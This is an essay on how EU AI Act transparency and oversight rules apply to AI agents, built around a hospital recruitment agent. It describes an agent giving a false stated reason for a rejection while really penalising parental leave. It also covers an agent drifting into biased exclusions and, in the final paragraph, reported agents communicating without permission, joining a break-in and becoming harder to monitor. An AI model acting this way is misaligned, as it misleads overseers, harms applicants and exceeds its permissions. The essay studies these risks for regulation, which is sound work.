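Under Article 13 the hospital must be able to interpret the agent's output, which now includes actions as well as scores. A language model can give written reasons, such as "rejected because I found no nursing licence". The recruiter can check that claim against the application, but the stated reason is poor evidence of why the model acted, because it may not match the process that produced the decision. The agent could have marked the nurse down for parental leave and still given the missing licence as the reason.

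Readings of the model's internal activity might expose such a mismatch. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks and try to identify which concepts are active while a model works. But these readings are inferences and can be wrong.

A provider should therefore not rely on these readings to show that it complies with Article 13. They could serve as an additional alarm that, for example, sends an application to the recruiter when the internal reading and the stated reason disagree. The provider would have to test how often the alarm is right, as with any other measure.

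The software firm that sells the recruitment agent may also be unable to measure the model's internal activity, because it may reach the model only through an online interface that returns text. The model company can measure this activity, but Article 13 does not require it to share the results. For now, the firm can help the hospital more by providing information that does not depend on whether the model's statements are true, such as links to the evidence, a log of every tool the agent used, and a list of pending actions.

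Article 13 also requires the provider to describe how the system performs, which is difficult if its behaviour changes in use. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change. Choosing among documented tools is normal operation if the provider tested it before sale. Learning that alters the model after sale may require a new conformity assessment. The hardest kind is gradual drift, in which the agent builds up memories or finds new ways to combine its tools. The recruitment agent might remember that the head of personnel tends to reject people with career breaks, and begin to leave such people out.

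Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace how its behaviour drifts. They recommend saving versions of its memory, tools and rules at set intervals and comparing its behaviour with the original assessment. Their conclusion follows from the Act's text, because a provider cannot vouch for a system that has become a different one since it was assessed. But they are wrong to present this as a standard that already applies, since the requirements do not cover recruitment agents until December 2027.

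### Flexible enough, or written for slower systems?

The argument that Article 14 is flexible enough for AI agents is that it prescribes little. It doesn't require a set number of approvals or a particular screen, and oversight measures must match the system's autonomy. Nannini and colleagues think the existing framework already addresses the risks of agents in principle, although providers lack guidance on how to apply it. On this view, a faster agent needs different measures under the same article, such as holds and narrower permissions.

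*Regulating AI Agents* takes the opposite view, arguing that the abilities listed in Article 14(4) "(naively) assume" that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions. Nannini and colleagues also quote a report in which The Future Society predicts that the technical standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

These abilities are hard to provide, as critics say, but that does not show that the requirement is misplaced. Product-safety law often sets conditions that some products cannot meet, and those products stay off the market. Article 14 should, for example, keep hospitals from using a recruitment agent that no recruiter can follow or stop. The article also does not require an action to be reversible if an overseer can block it first.

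The criticism is stronger where harm comes from many actions together, or from agents that belong to different organisations. The hospital's agent might negotiate interview times with the applicants' agents and favour nurses whose agents reply fastest. The draft guidelines consider linked agents together only if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose, which the applicants' agents arguably do not. The hospital's overseer could discover the pattern but would have no control over the applicants' agents.

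Many powerful agents also fall outside Articles 13 and 14. Being able to delete a company's database does not by itself make a coding agent high-risk. Nannini and colleagues find that if such software is not part of a physical product, no general rule in EU law requires its makers to show before sale that its normal operation will not harm people, though the law may require it to be secure against attackers.

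The independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had communicated without permission and taken part in a break-in at another company. Article 14 does not cover agents that a developer is testing for general capabilities, so the rules for general-purpose models matter more in this case. According to Uuk, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they changed their safety practices after recent incidents and requested information about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.
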